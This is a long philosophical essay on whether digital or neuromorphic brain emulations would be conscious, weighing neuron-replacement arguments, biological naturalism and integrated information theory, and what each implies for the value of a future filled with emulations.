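Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a dimmer one. If so, nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and badly mistaken, and nobody can identify a single neuron whose loss ends the experience.

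The reply also has to work if the surgeons start with all the neurons that encode vision. We would naturally expect Joe to then hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he could see. Chalmers finds this kind of mistake incredible. Mogensen avoids this result by adopting holism, the view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only as part of the whole. If holism is right, replacing the visual neurons can't remove sight and leave hearing in place.

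This is awkward for Chalmers, who accepts a form of holism himself. One way to reject holism is to agree with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may be unable to report such activity, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on the claim that rational people can tell what they are experiencing. Ned Block, who favours a biological theory, rejects that claim outright. According to Mogensen, Block thinks that Joe's introspection is failing, and that it begs the question to call Joe healthy merely because he is organised like a healthy person.

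Mogensen's reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and several other philosophers think are impossible. Mogensen responds that life evolved gradually from single cells to humans, which makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures hard to believe. Holism also has the strange consequence that if enough of someone's visual system were silicon, there might be no fact about whether they felt a toothache, even though the neurons involved in pain were intact.

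One version of the argument is for people who think every vague word has a sharp but unknowable boundary. Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing grows fainter until it disappears, but the socks it describes stay just as yellow. Experience could similarly keep its full content while the brain activity that carries it degrades, until the content suddenly disappears. Chalmers's objection to sudden disappearance is much weaker if the underlying change is gradual in this way.

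Mogensen points out that Bostrom's idea of fractional quantities of experience doesn't explain the end of the series. On this view, Joe could instead have less experience of exactly the same quality. But if the quality never changes, either the silicon system is conscious too or the experience suddenly disappears at the last step.

Mogensen seems to have shown that someone who already holds a biological theory can resist the fading argument without saying anything absurd. But this defence gives no independent reason to think silicon can't support experience.

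### From many chips to one program

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it directly supports only the claim that a brain made of chips would be conscious. In such a brain, a separate physical part does the work of each neuron and acts on its neighbours. In a digital emulation, the same few circuits do the work of billions of neurons. A processor reads numbers representing the state of a neuron and its inputs, calculates and stores the next state, then moves on to another neuron.

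Long thinks the fading argument doesn't apply to simulations, because it is hard to see how gradual replacement could turn a brain into one. Chalmers sketches a way it could. First, a tiny person replaces each neuron, receiving and passing on its signals. These people then gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. Chalmers holds that if the original causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the whole system is conscious, although the remaining person doesn't have its experiences.

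Whether an emulation would preserve the brain's functional organisation is disputed. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, notes that functionalism alone doesn't imply that a digital computer with the right program would be conscious. A functionalist needs an account of what it takes for a physical system to actually have an organisation, rather than merely be describable as having it. Shiller's *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness* (2023) considers possible requirements, which mostly concern how cohesive the parts playing each role must be. Several plausible requirements would rule out consciousness in a digital system built with current techniques, even if it implemented the same functional organisation as a human brain.

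Someone who accepts such a requirement still has to explain what happens while the workers merge. The system would talk normally throughout, so at some halfway point its reports would still no longer match its experience. But the critic has a better answer here than in the case of the chips, because the physical organisation changes as the workers merge. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for emulations on neuromorphic hardware, whose parts connect and interact like neurons, than for digital ones.

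### Karnofsky's parity argument

Holden Karnofsky argues more directly for digital consciousness in *Digital People FAQ* (2021). He first gives a version of the neuron replacement story, then asks readers to imagine him talking with an extremely detailed simulation of himself. The simulation insists that it is conscious, even after being shown proof that it is a simulation, just as Karnofsky would. He asks what rational basis he could have for thinking the simulation wrong if a reasoning process just like his, with access to all the same facts, reaches this conclusion.

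The argument depends on Karnofsky's view that consciousness, whatever else it is, causes people to say they are conscious, and that the material of the brain plays no part in this. A computer that processed information in the same patterns as a brain would say the same things for the same reasons.

Long concludes that this argument succeeds where the replacement argument fails. It requires only functional equivalence, which a successful simulation has almost by definition, and doesn't depend on surgery or a working hybrid of neurons and chips.

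That seems too generous. A perfect copy's report is no evidence of experience, so Karnofsky's argument relies on the copy having access to all the same facts, which a sceptic denies. If Karnofsky has a headache, one of the facts available to him is how it feels. A copy without experience would process the same information about the headache, but it would have no such feeling to know about.

The causal claim is more persuasive. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* argues that a program designed to talk like a conscious person might succeed for reasons quite unlike ours. But if engineers copied only the behaviour of synapses, without aiming for talk about consciousness, and the emulation produced such talk anyway, it would be an incredible coincidence for that talk to have an entirely new cause.

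Another commenter replied that careful copying does guarantee the same pattern of causes, but that those causes might no longer include experience. This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it has to say either that experience doesn't cause human talk about experience, or that something else can take over its causal role without any detectable difference. Both positions are uncomfortable, and the argument is useful mainly because it forces that choice.

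### How fine-grained an emulation must be

The discussion so far has been about a sufficiently detailed emulation. Mandelbaum argues that the wiring in a connectome almost certainly wouldn't be detailed enough. A connectome leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the nematode worm, whose wiring researchers mapped in 1986, every neuron and synapse is subject to this kind of chemical control. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations in people, probably without changing the wiring.

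Mandelbaum concludes that two positions remain. One is a biological theory, on which the brain's specific hardware is essential to consciousness. The other is what he calls subneural functionalism, on which the functions that matter lie below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below. He says the biological theory is still a serious possibility, but doesn't claim that it is true.

In an experiment that Block discusses, experimenters briefly flash twelve letters in three rows. People can name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then picks, but only three or four in total if nobody picks a row. Block concludes that they consciously see all twelve letters and can report only a few. That would be a problem for theories that equate consciousness with availability for report, such as global workspace theory. It would do little to weaken the case for conscious emulations,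 because an emulation would also copy whatever the brain does with the unreported letters. A functionalist could give up global workspace theory and still expect the emulation to be conscious.

The evidence about brain chemistry also fits Chalmers's argument. He requires an emulation to reproduce the brain in enough detail to determine its behaviour, and since drugs and hormones affect behaviour, the emulation has to include them. Mandelbaum's evidence therefore counts against emulations made from wiring diagrams, but not against more detailed ones.

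But extra detail in an emulation lowers the scale ratio R. Karnofsky cites a report with a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second for matching a human brain's inputs and outputs, and a high-end estimate of 10²². With Bostrom's near-limit computers and habitats that give each human 10 kilowatts of sunlight, R would be 2.5 billion at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 250 at 10²².

So p and R aren't independent. A civilisation could make its emulations more likely to be conscious by including more biology, but it would have fewer of them. Competition would favour including less. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion expects people to run emulations as efficiently as possible and to drop the synapses if they can, especially since the emulations would say they noticed no difference.

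Mandelbaum also doubts that unconscious emulations would do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and no reason to act. If so, a future without consciousness would be easy to recognise, because nothing would be happening in it. But an idle emulation would not be behaving like its original, and engineers would presumably keep adding detail until it acted. Karnofsky expects that digital people, if unconscious, would still believe they were conscious and keep expanding through space.

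### What follows if the replies succeed or fail

If all the replies fail, organisational invariance is probably true, and p should be high for any emulation that shares the brain's fine-grained organisation. That would include digital emulations, because the doubling-up argument would also succeed. The remaining doubt would mostly be about whether the engineers had left something out.

How much p should fall depends on which of the replies, if any, is right. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates objections that count against computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible from objections that raise practical obstacles to it. Godfrey-Smith's point about chips is partly practical. It greatly weakens the case that coarse emulations would be conscious, but a fine-grained functionalist could still expect a very detailed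 one to be conscious. The worries about implementation lower p for digital emulations but leave it roughly unchanged for neuromorphic ones.

Mogensen's reply removes support from both kinds. Someone who was undecided about functionalism until the fading argument raised their p should move back towards being undecided. To go much lower, they would need a positive reason to think that a living brain has something an emulation would lack.

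## Biological naturalism and what an emulation might lack

Mogensen's reply to Chalmers leaves open whether a living brain has anything that an emulation would lack. Biological naturalists think it does, because they hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems or of their neurobiology. They disagree about which properties matter, and so reach different conclusions about emulations.

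On the weak version, consciousness depends on what brains do, and biology matters because living tissue does it. Other materials could in principle do the same, though perhaps very few could. On the strong version, consciousness requires living material or living processes themselves. Metabolism, the chemistry by which cells take in energy and rebuild their parts, might be one of these processes. If so, a machine without it would feel nothing, however well it copied everything else. Neither version implies that all living things are conscious.

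Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalist. Some think computers could never match the abilities of a conscious animal. Others think a computer could match all of them and still feel nothing. Only the second position makes a future of unconscious emulations likely. If the first is right, attempted emulations would fail at talking, planning or remembering, and people would notice long before they let emulations settle a galaxy in place of humans.

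### Searle and the causal powers of brains

The philosopher John Searle, who named biological naturalism, held that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs digest food. A computer model of a stomach can track every acid and enzyme without digesting any food, and Searle thought that running the brain's algorithm on a computer would likewise produce no experience. As Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, he believed that consciousness needs the specific causal powers of neural tissue, meaning the physical effects its cells and chemistry can produce.

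Searle accepted that a machine made of other materials could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain, just as an artificial heart can pump blood. But he left it to neuroscientists to discover which powers matter, so his position counts against digital emulations without specifying what engineers should build instead.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

People often make the same argument with a hurricane instead of a stomach. They say that a simulated hurricane doesn't get the computer wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. The usual reply is that simulating a computation means performing it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really multiplies numbers, and that people can play Atari games on an emulated console.

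Chandaria and colleagues show why both examples are correct. A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a system but discards its material. A simulated hurricane therefore lacks the wind and water that are essential to a hurricane, while a simulated calculator can still add because addition needs only the pattern. In the same way, a simulated tikka masala isn't food, but digital currency is money.

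Neither example helps much in setting p. The hurricane is a good analogy for an emulation only if consciousness depends on the brain's material, and the calculator is a good one only if it doesn't. Some people answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to the simulated people inside it. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) replies that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute.

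Seth calls any digital computation that models a mechanism a "simulation", however detailed the model, so even a faithful digital emulation would be a simulation in his sense.

### Seth's argument from computation to life

Seth tries to fill the gap that Searle left, by explaining why life in particular would matter. Bradford Saad, in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, calls the article probably the most developed case for the view, although Saad rejects it. The argument has six main steps:

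1. A digital computer can be conscious only if some computation is enough for consciousness. It is often useful to describe brains as computing, but that doesn't show that computation is enough.
2. Engineers design computers so that software is separate from hardware. Evolution had no reason to separate what a brain does from what it is. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals from their own metabolism.
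3. Digital computation proceeds in discrete steps, and only their order matters. Brain activity also involves electromagnetic fields, diffusing chemicals, randomness and precise timing, which a digital computer can only approximate.
4. What people perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Emotions and moods come from similar guesses about the state of the body. They feel good or bad because they help to keep the body alive.
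5. The work of staying alive goes down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts, a process that biologists call autopoiesis. The free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems resist decay, treats this as another form of the process by which brains reduce errors in their predictions.
6. The processes behind experience may therefore be inseparable from living matter, in which case a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense.

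Seth also supports the second step with the idea of "mortal computation", which he borrows from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A digital program can outlast any machine that runs it, but only because the machine uses energy to keep its ones and zeros from changing by accident. Brains use so little energy that they probably can't be doing this, so any computation they do is likely to depend on the particular tissue that does it. If this is correct, it is also a reason to doubt Newberry's assumption that a digital mind would run on about 20 watts, and the scale ratio R may be lower than Newberry's figures imply.

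The third step seems weak by itself. An approximation loses something important only if consciousness depends on details finer than the approximation captures, and Schwitzgebel notes that digital computers are fast enough to approximate continuous and parallel processes well. The third step would matter if there were reason to think that consciousness depends on the physical process and not only on its pattern. The last three steps are meant to provide that reason.

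Seth leans towards the strong version but doesn't insist on a sharp distinction between the two. What looks like an intrinsic property of living matter may turn out to be a pattern of activity among smaller parts. He says life would still matter in that case, and accepts that his whole argument may be wrong.

### Seth on emulations and lifelike machines

Discussing whole brain emulation in a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth writes that a simulation of a brain and body, at any level of detail, would be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation. Anyone who expects an emulation to be conscious because it is detailed is therefore assuming computational functionalism.

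Seth also thinks that people who hope to upload themselves come close to contradicting themselves. If a simple network of artificial neurons captured everything important about a brain, it would be natural to expect a computer to reproduce consciousness. But people who want extremely detailed emulations presumably think simple networks leave something out. Seth takes this as a sign that something besides computation matters, and concludes that an upload is no more likely to contain a person than a weather simulation is to contain a hailstorm.

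This doesn't follow. The need for more detail shows that simple networks leave something out, but the missing part may still be a computation. It might take place inside neurons, at the level of molecules. This position is consistent and close to Mandelbaum's subneural functionalism, and it implies that a sufficiently detailed digital emulation would be conscious.

Seth is more open to other kinds of machine. Some neuromorphic chips communicate in spikes, as neurons do, and some use continuous electrical quantities instead of digital ones. What these chips do depends more closely on what they are made of, which makes them more like brains. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brainlike or more lifelike, and that such life need not be based on carbon. In the essay, he worries more about cerebral organoids, small brainlike structures that researchers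 grow from human stem cells, than about new language models.

Saad answers that similarity to a brain is relevant only if it is in the right respect. Better energy efficiency would make a computer more like a brain, but Saad sees no reason to think it would make the computer more likely to be conscious.

### Block on chemistry and Godfrey-Smith on metabolism

Ned Block distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. One role of pain is to make an animal withdraw from injury and avoid the cause in future, and in humans a particular kind of biological mechanism fills that role. Humans have both the roles and the mechanisms, so studying humans alone can't show which of them consciousness depends on. Chandaria and colleagues report that Block wants researchers to take seriously the "meat hypothesis", that consciousness requires the mechanisms as well as the roles.

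Block's evidence comes from comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. During at least one stage of their lives, their nervous systems are electrical except for chemical synapses where the nervous system meets the environment. In the animals that came later, including the ancestors of humans, electrical signals travel within neurons and chemicals carry messages between them. All the strong candidates for consciousness belong to this later group. Block suggests that consciousness may require this mixture of electrical and chemical signalling, though not the specific ions that animals use.

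That is weak evidence, because it compares two groups of animals that differ in many other ways. Comb jellies also never evolved complex brains. Chemical signalling might have mattered only because it allowed complex brains to evolve, and an emulation would copy a human brain's complexity without having to evolve it.

Christian de Weerd makes a similar point about warm blood in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks consciousness needs warm blood because warmth makes nerves conduct faster and keeps feedback loops in the brain stable. If so, a machine that was fast and stable for some other reason would already have what warm blood provides. A feature that every conscious animal needs might therefore be unnecessary in a machine.

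Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness seems hard to connect to the physical world partly because researchers have tried to connect them through computation, which leaves out most of what living matter does. According to de Weerd, Godfrey-Smith proposes thinking of being conscious as having a point of view. A living cell maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings and regulates what crosses it, so metabolism might help explain how points of view arose. The rhythms that spread across whole brains might explain why a person's experience is unified. Godfrey-Smith concludes that an artificial system could be conscious, but only if it were physically organised much like a brain.

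The argument from brain rhythms gives a reason for biology to matter, which the comb jellies don't, but it may not show that machines would lack experience. De Weerd points out that even if these rhythms explain why human experience is unified, a machine without them might still have disunified experiences, unless all experience has to be unified, which philosophers dispute. Disunified suffering would still be bad. An emulation without these rhythms could have an inner life very different from its original's, and a future populated by such emulations would still contain experience.

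### Testing the link between life and consciousness

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in a reply that Saad discusses, reduces Seth's positive case to the claims that only living things can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Critics have attacked both claims.

Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that only living things can have the features that biological naturalists link to consciousness. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, some analogue chips work in continuous time, and robots have bodies. If self-maintenance was useful to organisms, it may also be useful in machines. Schwitzgebel, in a reply that Saad also describes, argues that a robot could maintain itself and that desktop computers arguably already do.

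Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a specific property, engineers may soon build it into something that nobody would ordinarily call alive. If they keep switching to whatever machines currently lack, their position rests only on the current gaps between machines and living things. He suggests defining biological naturalism instead as the claim that no formal description captures what makes a system conscious. Engineers need a formal description of anything they build, so this would rule out consciousness in every emulation. But nobody could then specify what the emulation lacked, which is a serious drawback for a theory meant to explain consciousness.

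Matthias Michel disputes the claim that consciousness requires these features. In a passage that Saad quotes, he observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing and digesting under general anaesthesia. Self-maintenance therefore occurs in many cases where consciousness seems absent.

Michel's examples don't refute Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, just as a storm needs wind but wind can occur without a storm. Still, they show that the evidence for a link is weak, because consciousness and self-maintenance don't rise and fall together in a way that would suggest a connection.

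Researchers may be able to get better evidence about some features. De Weerd describes a proposal by Jonathan Birch to compare many species. If a biological property is necessary for consciousness, no animal without it should show independent signs of consciousness, such as certain kinds of learning. This method could test whether warm blood is necessary, because only some animals have it, but it couldn't test metabolism, which every animal has. The strong version, which is the least favourable to emulations, is therefore the hardest to test.

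Schwitzgebel has two objections to the idea that a machine could match a conscious being's abilities and still feel nothing. First, the idea implies that consciousness makes no difference to whether a system can learn, cooperate or pursue distant goals, although people naturally think consciousness does something important in the mind. Second, if intelligent aliens have evolved elsewhere, their chemistry probably varies a great deal, so it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with chemistry like ours were conscious.

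The alien argument works well against anyone who thinks consciousness needs carbon or a particular set of molecules. It is weaker against the strong version, because aliens that evolved would presumably all be alive and have some kind of metabolism, while an emulation would not.

After reading Seth's article, Saad was slightly less inclined towards biological naturalism, reasoning that a leading neuroscientist would have used better arguments if any existed. A small change seems right, because De Weerd describes biological naturalism as a research programme still in its infancy, and researchers may still develop better arguments.

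### Adding a metabolism and a body to the emulation

An obvious response to biological naturalism is to emulate more biology. Engineers could model the metabolism of each cell, along with a heart, lungs, gut and hormones, and put the whole simulated person in a simulated environment. Whether this would help depends on what biology contributes to consciousness.

| What consciousness requires | Digital emulation with a modelled metabolism and body | Neuromorphic emulation | Artificial system that maintains and rebuilds itself |
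|---|---|---|---|
| Weak version: biological functions that a computation can perform | Yes, if the model is detailed enough | Yes, if the copy is detailed enough | Yes, if it performs them |
| Weak version: physical processes such as electromagnetic fields | No, it only represents them | Possibly, if the hardware produces them | Possibly, if it produces them |
| Strong version: metabolism or living material | No | No | Possibly, if it counts as alive |

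The position in the top row is close to functionalism. De Weerd argues that most biological naturalists are best understood as functionalists who care about very fine details, and some of them might accept that a modelled body could supply what an emulation would otherwise lack. Seth agrees that if computation is enough, virtual bodies and environments should be enough too. Regulating a simulated heartbeat might then play the same role in an emulation's emotions as regulating a real one does in a person's.

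In the second row, extra modelling doesn't help, because the computer would calculate the strength of an electromagnetic field without producing the field. Different hardware might produce it. Saad adds that computers have physical effects as well as running programs, so even someone who thinks consciousness depends on non-computational functions needn't conclude that machines lack those functions.

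On the strong version, the problem with a simulated metabolism is that nothing depends on it. A person's brain dies if their metabolism fails, but a computer keeps running if the metabolism it simulates fails, and someone can restore the emulation from a backup. Engineers could make the computer lose power whenever the simulated body starved, but the machine still wouldn't be rebuilding its own parts. Seth similarly says that robots could have real needs for energy and repair without producing themselves as cells do.

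Modelling all this biology would also take much more computation, which could push R far below the 250 that followed from Karnofsky's high-end figure. If consciousness depends on functions that a computation can perform, modelling the biology might make emulations conscious that otherwise would not be. But if consciousness depends on metabolism itself, the extra computation would reduce the number of emulations without making any of them conscious.

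## Integrated information theory and the hardware an emulation runs on

Integrated information theory (IIT), created by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also implies that modelling more biology would not make a digital emulation conscious. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, not on whether the system is alive. A digital computer differs greatly from a brain in this respect, even when it runs a perfect copy of one. A machine with a more brain-like physical layout might be conscious.

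### From experience to phi

IIT starts from experience and infers what kind of physical system could have it. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues list five features that they think every experience has. An experience exists for its own subject, is this particular experience, forms a single whole, has definite limits, and has an internal structure. They treat these as self-evident axioms and turn each into a requirement for physical systems. For example, because an experience exists for its own subject, a conscious system must have causal power over itself. Because an experience is a single whole, this power must belong to the whole system and not only to its parts. Phi measures how far a system meets these requirements.

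In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) illustrate phi with three logic gates, each of which takes its inputs from the other two. Gate A turns on if at least one of its inputs is on, gate B if both are, and gate C if exactly one is. Suppose A is on and the others are off. At the next step A will turn off, B will stay off and C will turn on. Only two of the eight possible earlier states could have led to the present one. The system has causal power over itself in the sense that its present state narrows eight possible pasts to two and eight possible futures to one.

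We can test whether that power belongs to the whole by cutting the connections into one gate and feeding it random signals instead. With random inputs, B would wrongly turn on a quarter of the time, so the system would still reach the correct next state three times in four. With random inputs to C, it would do so only half the time. Every way of cutting these gates into two groups loses something. Phi is roughly the causal power lost in the least damaging cut. IIT uses that cut because if any cut made no difference, the whole would have no causal power beyond that of its parts. The full calculation also covers the system's past and what each gate or pair of gates implies separately, and for these three gates Tononi and Koch get a phi of 1.92.

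Phi would be zero if the gates formed a one-way chain, with A driving B, B driving C and no feedback. Tononi and Koch point out that, over a limited time, a larger one-way network can reproduce the input and output of any network with feedback. Two systems can therefore behave identically even though one has high phi and the other has none.

The last step is to decide which systems count as conscious. If gates A, B and C also connect to D and E, many overlapping groups may have some phi, including A with B, all three gates, and all five. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the group with the highest phi is conscious, and the theory calls that group a complex. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair has some phi, but each brain contains a complex with far more, so the pair isn't a third mind. The rule also applies to scale, so if phi is highest when whole neurons are the units,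 the molecules inside them don't have a separate experience.

Current versions of IIT use one phi to identify complexes and another, written Φ, to measure how much consciousness a complex has. The value of 1.92 comes from an older version, so it isn't comparable with more recent figures.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a small system and a computer that simulates it. The system has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, arranged like an ordinary stored-program machine. Four registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold a table of what each state leads to. A component called a multiplexer combines the two to find the next state, and a clock then lets the registers change. The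 computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the system, but it goes through the same sequence of states for as long as both run.

| | Four-unit system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | One, containing every unit | 24 small ones |
| Φ | 391.25 | At most 6 in each complex |
| Result of choosing a different system to simulate | Causal structure changes substantially | Causal structures stay simple and similar |

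The figure of 391.25 that Chandaria and colleagues report is in "ibits", which measure causal power within a system and differ from ordinary bits. The computer as a whole has a system phi of zero, so it isn't a complex. Findlay and colleagues also treated groups of the computer's parts as single units to see whether the right structure appeared at a coarser scale, but it didn't.

They then replaced P, Q, R and S with four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of on-off cells. The new system had a very different causal structure from the old one, but the computer simulating it still consisted of small, simple complexes. Changing the simulated system made little difference to the computer as a physical object.

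Findlay and colleagues extend this result to computers in general. Enlarging the 117-unit machine could let it run any program, but its signals would still pass through narrow central pathways, which prevent a large complex from forming. They conclude that a computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without replicating human experience.

The conclusion is only a possibility, because the calculation covers 117 units and nobody can calculate phi exactly for a machine large enough to emulate a brain. Extending the result to such a machine depends on an argument about its layout. That argument seems strong for computers with the same bottlenecks as the 117-unit system, but a machine with a very different arrangement of processors would need its own analysis.

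Chandaria and colleagues object that P, Q, R and S have a different algorithmic structure from the 117-unit computer, although the outputs match. Most functionalists don't think matching outputs are enough for consciousness, so they could accept the result without giving up functionalism. This objection applies less to emulations, which copy the brain's internal steps as well as its outputs. If IIT is right, the machine's physical connections would still determine whether an emulation was conscious.

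### What IIT implies about an emulated brain

Tononi and Koch hold that a computer simulating the relevant parts of a human brain, down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses, would experience next to nothing. In their view, consciousness requires real causal power, and the simulated neurons have none of their own. They compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

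Unlike Searle, Tononi and Koch have a theory of which causal powers matter, so they can say what to look for in the computer, which is as real as any brain. They suspect that its transistors would form many tiny complexes and no large one. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, and its causal power is probably greatest over the computer's very short clock intervals. A neuron can have thousands of inputs, and Tononi and Koch think its causal power is greatest over about a tenth of a second.

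The tiny complexes may have tiny experiences, but *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer would break down into such complexes whatever software it was running. If so, any experiences in a machine running a city of happy emulations would be no different from those in a machine running a payroll, and a future of such machines would contain none of the emulated people's happiness.

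For anyone who accepts this, p is close to zero for digital emulations at every level of detail, and adding detail would only lower R.

IIT doesn't rule out artificial minds. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Tononi and Koch likewise see no reason why hardware-level neuromorphic models of the brain could not one day approximate human consciousness. The theory's objection to digital computers is based on their physical layout.

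Marshall and colleagues are more cautious about neuromorphic hardware, because nobody has yet done the calculation. Such hardware lacks the bottlenecks that break up an ordinary computer, but those bottlenecks also made it feasible to calculate phi for the 117 units. They propose building a model of a neuromorphic computer, having it simulate a simple system, and comparing the two causal structures. The hardware might have little causal power over itself, a rich structure that matches the simulated system, or a rich structure unrelated to it.

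That last possibility would be a serious problem for a population of emulations. The hardware would be conscious, but we could learn nothing about what it was feeling from an emulation's cheerful account of its day. The emulations might also be harder to count. Tononi and Koch think that if two human brains were linked strongly enough, a single mind would replace the original two. The same reasoning applies to two neuromorphic emulations on closely connected hardware, so an engineer who wanted a million separate people would have to keep the connections between them weak.

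### Replacing Tononi's neurons

Chalmers used the gradual replacement of neurons to defend functionalism, but it is also the basis of an objection to IIT. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines tiny robots replacing all of Tononi's neurons with digital equivalents without his knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends IIT and still insists that his own consciousness is the one thing he is sure of. When someone shows him a scan of his head, he can refuse to believe it, deny that he is conscious, or drop his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to drop the objection, and argues that the real Tononi would have to call him a zombie who is mistaken about himself.

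In a second version, torturers switch Tononi to his digital neurons, torture him, and switch him back. If IIT is right, nobody felt the torture, although Tononi remembers it as agony. Shanahan then imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before the switch back. Someone who believes IIT should gladly accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

He is probably right about that, but someone could refuse the money without believing that the twin feels pain. Someone 90 per cent sure of IIT would still face a 10 per cent chance of being tortured, and could reasonably want far more than $10,000 to accept that risk. The example shows how much a small credence can matter when the stakes are high, but it gives little evidence about which theory is true.

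Shanahan also assumes that phi would fall steadily as the digital neurons took over. This would be true if a single central computer replaced the biological neurons. But in his story each neuron is replaced by its own device, connected where the neuron was. This arrangement is closer to neuromorphic hardware than to a digital emulation. Whether phi would fall depends on whether each device counted as one unit. Marshall and colleagues say that larger units must have integrated causal power of their own, and a device with an ordinary processor might fail that test. So even a follower of IIT might not know whether the twin is conscious without a detailed description of the devices.

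IIT also weakens Chalmers's case against a sudden loss of experience. His case relied on no known law having such a jump, but IIT has one. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of a brain, a single experience would at some point split abruptly into two.

Shanahan's best point is that when Tononi says he is certain he is conscious, he hasn't measured his own phi, and the processes that lead him to say it would run in the same way if his phi were low. So it is hard to see how IIT could justify his certainty but not his twin's. Shanahan admits that functionalism has the same difficulty, since people can't inspect their brain's functional organisation either. But a functionalist can at least give the same answer for both men, because they have the same organisation.

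### Tononi's conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that IIT assigns consciousness to the wrong things. He had earlier pointed out that a simple circuit for decoding error-correcting codes, if large enough, would have a far higher phi than a person. Tononi accepted this conclusion in his reply and added that even a flat square grid of identical logic gates would be conscious.

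The phi of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. A grid with a million times as many gates would have about a thousand times as much phi, so a large enough grid would have more phi than any human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Gates arranged in a single line would have very little phi, however long the line.

Tononi replied that science often overturns common sense and that IIT should be judged by how well it explains facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Tononi also argued that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than people suppose, because the viewer is aware of countless locations and the distances between them. A grid of gates has a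 matching structure of causal relations.

Aaronson answered that people have to start from clear cases to know what the word "consciousness" means. If a new kind of thermometer gave a lower temperature for boiling water than for ice, scientists would replace the thermometer. He also thought Tononi was inconsistent about the cerebellum. If we can't use common sense to rule out a conscious grid, we can't use it to rule out a cerebellum with a separate experience of its own, and then IIT gets no credit for predicting that there isn't one. In response to the argument about the wall, he pointed out that a rope also looks like a structured series of points, but IIT implies that a line of gates isn't conscious.

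The reply about the cerebellum seems only partly right. Patients who lose it still report their experiences, so IIT explains why those experiences don't depend on it, even if nobody can say whether the cerebellum had other experiences of its own. The theory also has some experimental support. Researchers inspired by IIT stimulate a patient's cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming, and simple in deep sleep or under several kinds of anaesthetic.

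But other theories of consciousness can also explain this result, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge, and every such test uses a human brain. In a brain, the organisation that functionalists care about and the physical connections that IIT measures change together. The two theories make different predictions only in cases such as emulations, where nobody can independently check which is right.

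The grid also raises a problem for using IIT to choose between populations. If more Φ means more consciousness, and more consciousness means more value, the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with enormous grids of gates rather than humans or emulations. Most people would probably see this as a reason to doubt IIT, or to deny that the quantity of consciousness is what makes a life valuable.

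### Whether to judge the program or the hardware

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept IIT's premise that consciousness must depend on what a system is in itself, not on how an observer describes it. They think IIT's analysis of computers violates this premise, because calling something a digital computer and treating its hardware elements as the units already relies on an observer's description. The units that best capture the machine's own organisation might be combinations of many hardware elements.

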